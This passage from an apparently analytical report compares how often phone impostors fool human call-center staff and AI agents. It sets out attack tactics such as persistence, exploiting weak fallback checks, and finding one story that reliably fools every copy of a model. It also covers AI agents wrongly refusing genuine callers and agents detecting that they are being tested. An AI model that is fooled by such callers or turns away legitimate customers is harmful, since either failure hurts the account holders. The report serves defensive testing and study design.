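There is good evidence that success rates differ among call centers because some identity checks are weaker than others. Callers succeeded in all 30 calls to the three large carriers, where they could answer at least one accepted question, but in only nine of 20 calls to the two virtual carriers, where they could answer none. These were different companies, so something besides the questions might have contributed. But T-Mobile's ten calls are hard to explain any other way, because the callers failed its two strong checks and passed only the weak one. The UK test suggests that banks also had weak fallback checks. Check strength can't explain the differences among the tax office, bank staff and Twente results, because those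 employees had no set procedure for checking a caller.

Within individual tests, people complied less often with more serious requests. The Australian operators gave nobody access to an account but often gave bad advice. A third of the bank employees who gave a user name withheld the password. In the ViKing role play, 49 of 80 participants revealed the chief executive's phone number and 35 revealed a password, although the cover stories may also have differed.

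Across the tests, the seriousness of a request is a poor predictor of how often staff comply. Carrier representatives handed over control of a customer's phone number in 78% of calls, although this could harm the customer far more than most of the other requests in the table. At Twente, 46% of the staff who remembered no warning ran software for a caller, while 59% of untrained staff gave their office key to a visitor, as Bullée reported for CREST. Giving a stranger a key is hardly less serious than running software for one, but it may be harder to refuse someone in person than over the phone.

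Some evidence suggests that persistence helps. The Australian operators always refused at first, so a caller who accepted the first answer would have got nothing. Whether improvising works better than following a script is conjecture, because none of these tests randomly assigned the same kind of staff to scripted and unscripted callers. The carrier calls were scripted and succeeded more often than any of the tax office calls, but the recorded message was also scripted and mostly failed. A skilled improviser would probably beat both. Bullée and colleagues had four students read one script and found no significant difference between them, but with about 12 calls each, only a very large difference would have shown up.

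Explaining the differences by year or sector is also conjecture. The tax office's rate fell by half and then rose again within six years, so two tests a decade apart can differ without any long-term trend. Most sectors appear only once or twice, each time with a different request, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the sector from the effect of the request.

Companies in the same sector can also differ widely. Among the Australian banks, ANZ's operators discouraged callers from using the partner's login in more than 80% of instances, while "other banks" recommended it to over two-thirds of callers. "Other banks" presumably means only some of them, since if all seven had exceeded two-thirds, the overall rate would have been at least 58% rather than the reported 50%.

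### What repetition does

A low rate per attempt can still mean near-certain success for a patient attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of another, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At 2% per person, roughly Verizon's figure for phone simulations, an attacker who tries 100 people has about an 87% chance of at least one success. At 35%, the tax office's best result, three calls give about a 73% chance. The recorded message, at 3.7% per phone, would have a better than even chance after 19 phones.

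Repeated calls also help reconcile the DEF CON results with the others. In the 2010 contest, employees at 14 of 15 companies gave away some information, but contestants made an average of nine calls per company. A 26% success rate per call would produce that result. The contestants may have been no more persuasive per call than the tax auditors, and they were asking for much less.

The formula overstates the chance of at least one success when attempts share a cause of success or failure. Treating the carriers as one population with a 78% success rate gives a 95% chance that at least one of two calls succeeds. Applying the formula to each carrier separately and averaging the results gives 87%. Most of the failed calls were to US Mobile, where a second call would probably fail too. Failures among identical AI agents could be even more closely correlated.

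Differences between employees also matter. Verizon reports that, according to its data contributors, policy violations are often concentrated in a small group of employees. This describes violations in general, but susceptibility to impostors may follow the same pattern. If two employees in a company of 100 always did what a phone impostor asked and the other 98 never did, the average success rate would be 2%. An attacker who phoned everyone would be certain to succeed, while one who picked a single employee at random and phoned them 100 times would still have only a 2% chance.

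Staff can also warn each other, which makes later calls less likely to succeed. The university's journalism school noticed Tu and colleagues' scam less than three hours after it began, and emailed a warning to all its staff less than two hours later. This hardly affected the experiment, because the school had under 2% of the phones in the sample. In a company the size of that school, one email could have reached everyone the attacker still planned to call.

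On the other hand, an attacker learns from failed calls. If a technician refuses a reset because the caller has no employee number, the attacker will have one when calling the next technician. The odds of success then rise with each call, so the formula's answer is too low.

### Can the figures be averaged?

The average success rate across the seven tests in the table of intervals depends on how they are combined. In the six tests with live callers, 241 of 450 attempts succeeded, or 54%. Adding the seventh test, which used a recorded message, lowers the rate to 352 of 3,450, or 10%, because that test supplies most of the attempts. If all seven tests count equally, the average is 46%.

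The 10% figure is also less precise than its large total makes it seem. Its Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 11%, but none of the seven tests had a result in that range.

Statistical methods for combining studies that disagree estimate both an average rate and how much the true rate varies between settings. But the average is only useful if the settings represent a wider group that the reader cares about. It is hard to say what group a tax office, a bank, two universities and five phone companies represent, especially when the callers asked them for different things.

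A range is easier to defend than a single rate. In the six tests with live callers, between 32% and 78% of attempts succeeded, and every caller sought something that could do real damage. Even if the tests measured different things, a security chief who has never tested her staff can reasonably conclude that a live caller may succeed often, and that a vendor who promises a failure rate of 1% needs to justify that figure.

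The argument against pooling the results also applies to reporting their range. The two ends are only the most extreme published results, so one more published test could move either of them. A company with a strict callback rule might do much better than 32%. Readers also tend to take the middle of a range as typical, but the middle of this one, 55%, describes none of the six tests well. None of the tests had callers phone an IT help desk for a password reset, so the range may not include the rate that many companies most want to know.

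The range is still useful for rough planning if each rate is given with a description of its test. A single average isn't useful, even for the two most similar tests. In 2004 and 2007, TIGTA's auditors phoned staff of the same agency, posed as the same help desk and asked for the same two things. Across both tests they succeeded with 96 of 202 people, or 48%, which is well above the 2004 rate and well below the 2007 rate.

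## How to test people and AI agents on equal terms

To test whether an AI agent resists phone impostors as well as people do, a company has to decide which people to compare it with. Most published figures describe ordinary employees, but the agent would usually replace trained phone staff, who are backed by software checks and supervisors. Some security researchers would skip the human comparison because they think neither a person nor a model should decide who a caller is.

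### Whose performance should count

Ordinary employees are a practical baseline because auditors and academics have already tested them. They are also the right comparison for some agents, such as one that reads an employee's messages and acts on them, since it will get messages from impostors posing as the help desk just as the employee would. But this baseline is too lenient for an agent on a service line, because that agent has customer records and a procedure that office workers lack.

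Trained phone staff have the same records and rules as the agent that might replace them. If the agent handles both impostors and genuine callers better than they do, the company gains from the switch. But matching them may not be good enough, because trained staff sometimes skip required checks. TIGTA's *Authenticating Callers’ Identity on Business and Practitioner Telephone Lines* (2025) describes a fraud on two IRS phone lines, one for businesses and one for tax professionals. Before releasing anything, representatives had to consult a tool that warns of suspected identity theft and, if it gave a warning, read the notes on earlier calls, but they didn't always do so. Fraudsters called repeatedly, and later representatives gave them what they needed even though the notes recorded their first requests. The report gives no success rate per call and doesn't show how often staff skip steps.

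The best argument for testing the whole process is that customers care more about whether their money is gone than about who made the mistake. In the IRS case, investigators identified over $93 million in fraudulent refund checks to 20 businesses and stopped payment on most of them. Losses were at least $2.7 million, about 3% of the total. A test of the representatives alone would have missed the later safeguard of stopping payment.

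However, a good result for the whole process can hide a weak part. The fraudsters still got taxpayers' information, and when IRS staff raised a case in June 2024, no one passed it further up until August. If an agent let through ten times as many of these callers, the investigators might not keep up.

Abbas and Xu would not let whoever answers the call decide whether the caller is genuine. They want a separate system to check a credential and record who the caller is, who vouched for that identity, how strong the evidence was and when it expires. Neither the caller nor the model can change the record by writing something, and the agent's tools check it before acting. Without such evidence, the agent can correctly conclude only that it can't verify the caller. Lee and colleagues gave mobile carriers similar advice about human staff. They recommended that customers who phone for support prove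 their identity by logging in to a website or app, and that carriers let customers block phone requests for account changes, so that changes can be made only in a shop.

This is good advice whether people or software take the calls, but a comparison is still needed because external systems fail too. In 2015 criminals got into about 104,000 taxpayers' accounts through an IRS website and failed to get into about 100,000 others, according to testimony in *Senate Hearing 114-322*. The site decided whom to let in, without any employee involved in the decisions, by asking for Social Security numbers, dates of birth and answers to personal questions, which the criminals had obtained elsewhere. Abbas and Xu could fairly reply that personal questions are a poor credential and that a better one would have stopped more attempts.

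Customers who have lost their credential are harder to handle, as the real Martin Oakes would be if he lost his phone. Whoever handles these exceptions can still make both kinds of mistake, and can also reveal account details to a caller the system has rejected.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, allows developers to omit a human baseline if they explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of reference. For caller authentication, that reference point could be a fixed limit, such as no account changes without a valid credential. Such a limit would work for routine requests but not for exceptions.

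Trained staff seem the best main comparison for an AI agent on a service line, provided both work with the same external checks. Researchers can then track each impostor who fools either one to see whether the rest of the process catches him.

### What has to match

| Condition | How published tests differ | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Carrier staff moved phone numbers; the agents in SEA could send money | Use one request that could do the same harm in both tests |
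| Attacker's knowledge | From a bare name to detailed personal records | Give the callers to both sides the same facts |
| Tools for checking | Some office workers had only an address book | Provide the same records and the same people to call back |
| Written policy | Office workers often had none; agents get instructions in every conversation | Use one policy and keep it visible to staff during calls |
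| Number of tries | One call per account at the carriers; up to eight requests per conversation in SEA | Set the same limits on requests and repeat calls |
| Channel | Testers phoned people but mostly typed to agents | Use the same phone line, or the same chat window |
| Time pressure | Staff have a queue; most agents in tests don't | Keep the usual queue and targets for call length |
| Stakes | Real jobs and accounts, or simulated ones | Use accounts that look real but belong to the researchers |

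People and AI agents need the same information and powers in the test, and each should otherwise work as they would on an ordinary day. The test shouldn't remove other differences between them. If an agent never gets tired, for example, that is part of what the company would be buying.

Stakes are the hardest condition to match because an agent has no job to lose. The closest equivalent is whether the agent can detect that it is being tested. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting AI evaluations, includes controls for this. People also behave differently when they know about a test, so testers should mix the false calls with genuine ones and warn neither the staff nor the agents.

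### Text attacks and phone calls

In the simulations that He and colleagues ran, impostors could reach an agent only by sending it written messages. The agent could see exactly how a name was spelled and compare it with a record, while a technician on the phone might hear the name once, over a bad line, from somebody who sounds close to tears. But an attacker who types can paste a link or hide commands in a message, which a caller can't do. A success rate from a text attack is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would do on the phone, and even weaker evidence of how it compares with people who took calls.

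*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder ordinary customer service is for agents by phone than in text. It used 278 tasks, such as returns and flight changes, with simulated customers. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI, released between late 2025 and early 2026, completed 31% to 51% when the customer spoke clearly in an American accent. The same systems completed 26% to 38% with background noise, interruptions and a range of accents.

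The gap isn't due to the channel alone. The voice systems ran on different models from GPT-5. GPT-5 could also take time to reason before replying, while a caller expects an immediate answer. In clear audio, the voice systems did nearly as well as text models that answer without reasoning first.

A voice agent that can't make out anyone's answers will turn away most impostors, so a test with only false callers would give it a high score for security. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), voice agents completed 38.7% of their tasks in clean audio but only 8.6% with a television on in the background, although some of the setups lacked noise reduction, which might have helped. In 44.4% of the calls that received verdicts, the agent obeyed the rule about account access but failed to make the correct change.

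### How often genuine callers fail

Few companies publish how many genuine callers they turn away, but there is good evidence about one common check, the security question. Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015), in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, studied the questions Google asked people who had lost access to their accounts. Bursztein and Caron (2015), in *New Research*, summarized the results, which covered millions of recovery attempts. Among English-speaking users in the US, 40% couldn't recall their answers when they needed them.

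| Check | Genuine users who pass | Attackers who pass within ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 79% | 6.9% |
| Father's middle name | 74% | 14.6% |
| Both of these questions | 59% | 1% |
| First phone number | 55% | – |
| Library card number | 22% | – |
| Frequent flyer number | 9% | – |
| Code sent by text message | Over 80% | – |
| Code sent by email | Nearly 75% | – |

Asking both of the easiest questions would stop nearly all guessers, but it would also lock out an estimated 41% of genuine users. Google never asked two questions together, so these combined rates come from multiplying the separate ones, which assumes that remembering one answer is independent of remembering the other. People who remember one are probably more likely to remember the other, so somewhat more than 59% might pass both.

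Bursztein and Caron report that 37% of people give false answers to security questions, hoping to make the answers harder to guess. But many choose the same false answers, which makes guessing easier.

These figures come from web forms, and phone staff may be more forgiving. A representative can accept "Saint Mary's" for "St. Mary's School", or give a hint, which helps impostors as well as real customers. A criminal who has bought the victim's records also doesn't need to guess, as the attackers in the table did.

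In a call center case study published by Pindrop (2022), which sells caller authentication technology, genuine customers passed the security questions only 46% of the time. Security Magazine reported that fraudsters passed 92% of the time in that study, and more than 25% of the time in all three of the company's case studies. Biometric Update's *KBA twice as helpful to bad actors as customers* gives the customers' rate as 42%.

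The fraudsters' pass rate may be too high, because a fraudster who passes the questions and empties an account is easier to identify than one who fails and hangs up, as a forgetful customer might. This error affects the customers' rate less because fraudsters are so rare. But the case study describes one call center that a vendor chose to publicize, so it is better evidence that genuine customers can fail this often than that they usually do.

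Voice agents also cause false refusals by mishearing correct answers. *τ-Voice* instructed its agents to have customers spell names letter by letter, but that doesn't always work. According to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), telecom customers gave their phone numbers in the format the system had requested, and the software still often got them wrong. The agents asked again or transferred the caller to a person. In some cases they couldn't recover even when customers spelled out their names. Ray and colleagues found that diverse accents reduced the performance of xAI's system by 38% in clear audio but hardly affected Google's, so an average can hide a group of customers whom the agent rarely understands.

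Refusing a genuine caller can do more harm than making them call again. If the IRS suspects identity theft, it suspends the tax return, and the taxpayer has to phone a special line to prove who they are and get their refund. That line received about 2.4 million calls in the 2026 filing season, and the IRS answered 19% of them, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season* (2026). The 81% of calls that went unanswered isn't a false refusal rate, because some callers may have been impostors and many people must have called more than once. Still, a taxpayer who can't get through is left without their refund, just as if the IRS had refused them.

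### When almost everyone is genuine

In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration began running fraud checks on benefit claims made by phone and holding each claim for three days. Only two of more than 110,000 claims had a high probability of fraud, according to an internal document described in Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025). The checks slowed retirement claim processing by 25%. AARP reported that the agency later dropped the hold.

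The agency had a better case for its checks on callers who wanted their benefits paid into a different bank account. It told Fortune (2025) that requests involving 20,000 Social Security numbers had failed a security measure in about four weeks, and that its measures had helped avoid $19.9 million in losses. But genuine callers fail security measures too. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025), the agency said up to 72% of the people it flagged never resubmitted their requests, which it took as a sign that many weren't legitimate. That is plausible, but the 72% would also include any genuine callers who gave up.

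Public debate about these checks also confused two percentages. An engineer at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, said that 40% of calls to change bank details came from fraudsters. The agency's actual figure was that 40% of this type of fraud involved a phone call, which could be true even if nearly every caller was honest.

An invented example shows how much the share of impostors matters. A bank gets 75,600 calls a month from people who want to change something on their account. Pindrop estimated that impostors made 1 in 756 of all contact center calls at the end of 2023, according to Biometric Update. At that rate, 100 of the bank's calls come from impostors and 75,500 from genuine customers.

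| | Staff | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors accepted, of 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
| Genuine customers refused, of 75,500 | 1,510 (2%) | 4,530 (6%) |
| Impostors among all callers refused | 80 of 1,590 (5%) | 95 of 4,625 (2%) |

The agent is four times as good at stopping impostors, but to stop 15 more of them it turns away 3,020 more customers, about 200 per impostor. If each wrongly refused customer costs the bank $10 in extra work and lost business, the additional refusals cost $30,200 a month, so the agent is worth using only if the average account takeover costs more than about $2,000.

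If the same number of calls included 1,000 impostors in a month, the agent would stop 150 more of them than the staff would, and the break-even cost would fall to about $200. At Social Security's rate of about one suspicious claim in 55,000, the bank would get one or two impostors a month, and the agent's strictness would have almost no benefit to offset its cost.

The bank could also offer refused callers another way to prove their identity, such as visiting a branch. If nine in ten of the customers the agent refused proved their identity this way, only 453 would remain locked out. Callers refused by staff would need the same option for the comparison to be fair.

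### What an average hides about copies

Suppose impostors succeed in 5% of calls to a bank's staff and 5% of calls to its AI agent. The staff vary, and any story has about a 5% chance of working on whoever answers. The agent is a single model, and of 100 stories, 5 always work on it and 95 never do. An attacker who tries the stories one by one needs about 17 calls on average to find one that works. He can then use it on 1,000 accounts and take over all of them, while 1,000 calls to the staff would get him about 50 accounts.

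Real agents are less uniform than this, because a model can respond differently to the same message, as GPT-5.1 did to Zhang and Yang's forged consent. People can also fail together when their employer's procedure is bad, as T-Mobile's representatives did in all ten calls. But copies of one model share everything that makes them gullible, not just a procedure, and the average success rate doesn't reflect this.

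An attacker can also retry more easily against an AI agent than against human staff. If he keeps phoning a small help desk, he may reach someone who recognizes his voice. An agent can take many calls at once, and an attacker who finds out which model it uses may be able to rent the same model and practice on it without phoning the company.

Some of this also helps the company. After a failed call to one copy of an agent, the company can add a note about it to every other copy's instructions within seconds, and software can lock the account until somebody investigates. The IRS had such notes, but its representatives didn't always read them.

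Repairs spread just as quickly, because a company can give new security rules to every copy of an agent at once, whereas a training course reaches employees one by one and its effect fades. Any side effects of the rules also reach every copy. The rules in He and colleagues' study made GPT-5.4 safer but also more likely to refuse genuine requests.

A test of an agent should therefore report results for each story as well as the average, including how many stories ever worked and how often the most successful one worked. The company should repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change, because the old success rate was measured on a system that is no longer in use.

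### A help desk study

A fair study could use the request from the Oakes example, a password reset for an employee who says he has lost his phone. The researchers would work with several companies that are considering an AI agent and together have 65 help desk technicians. For three months, their phone systems would randomly send each reset call to a technician or the agent. Both would use the same policy, staff directory and software checks, and anyone who reached the agent could ask for a person.

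Most calls would come from real employees with real problems, including forgotten numbers, noisy rooms and lost phones. The researchers would mix in a few false calls. Hired callers would pose as invented employees whose accounts looked normal but gave access to nothing. Each technician would get only four false calls in the three months, because technicians who heard from an impostor every hour would soon suspect everyone.

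Half of the false callers would know only a name and job title, and half would also know the employee number and manager's name. Within each half, the technician or agent could reach the invented manager in half of the calls. Unlike SEA, this study could separate the effect of the caller's knowledge from the effect of being able to check with the manager.

The number of calls depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula for the number of calls to each side is:

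n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If staff accept 20% of impostors and the agent accepts 10%, n is 196.

Calls to the same technician tend to have similar results, so the study needs more calls. If each technician takes m calls and the correlation between results for the same technician is r, the researchers should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. With four calls each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3, which gives about 255 calls. Sixty-five technicians taking four calls each would be enough, for a total of 260.

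The callers should use 260 different stories, telling each one once to a technician and once to the agent. Repeating a few stories many times would reveal little about the agent, because its copies may respond to each one similarly. Writing the stories would take about 260 hours at the rate reported by He and colleagues, who spent an hour on each task. Separately, the researchers could try 30 of the stories ten times each on the agent to see how consistently each story works, without deceiving any more staff.

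False refusals are probably rarer, so comparing them takes more calls. Detecting a difference between 10% and 5% takes 432 genuine calls per side, or about 1,250 if each technician takes 20 and the correlation is again 0.1. The help desks would get these calls anyway. If both sides rarely fell for impostors, the study would be too small to rank them. Distinguishing 2% from 1% takes over 2,300 impostor calls per side, even before allowing for correlation.

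The main outcomes would be the share of false callers who get a working password on their first call and the share of genuine callers who don't get one. The researchers would also record whether callers succeeded within three calls, how long each call took and whether a later safeguard detected any false reset. They would need to review the conversations as well as the accounts because, as Meyer and colleagues point out, the final state of a database can't show whether an agent revealed protected information along the way.

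Transfers and dropped calls each need their own category. If the agent transfers an impostor to a technician who then resets the password, the impostor has succeeded even though the agent didn't make the mistake. A dropped call stops an impostor without any judgment on the agent's part. In Meyer and colleagues' benchmark, 55 of 3,300 calls never became a connected conversation.

The researchers would find false refusals by contacting every refused employee within a day, through a manager or in person. They would then not have to guess, as Social Security did, what a lack of response meant. These checks could also expose a real impostor, since at Pindrop's rate one or two of 1,300 supposedly genuine calls would come from impostors.

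*Evaluation Cards* recommends a pilot to calibrate the baselines before the main test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says researchers should publish afterwards how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and any remaining differences between the human and AI tests.

The study would deceive technicians at work, and asking them to consent to each call would spoil the test. Lee and colleagues sought approval from their university's ethics board even though they were studying carriers' policies. They used only accounts they controlled and made no recordings. A help desk study would need recordings or detailed notes, so technicians should know that the company records calls, and the researchers should remove names before analysis.

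The companies could tell technicians at the start of the year that some calls may be tests, without saying when. This might make them slightly more careful, but that seems acceptable if it avoids deceiving them entirely. The callers shouldn't use stories about dying relatives or threaten anyone's job, even though criminals do. Each technician should get an explanation afterwards and a chance to withdraw their data. Managers should see only combined results and agree in advance not to punish anyone, because a technician who expects punishment has a reason to refuse genuine callers.

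Deceiving the agent raises fewer of these concerns, but a story that repeatedly works on it may also work at every company that uses the same model. The researchers should therefore tell the developer and give it time to respond before they publish the story's wording.
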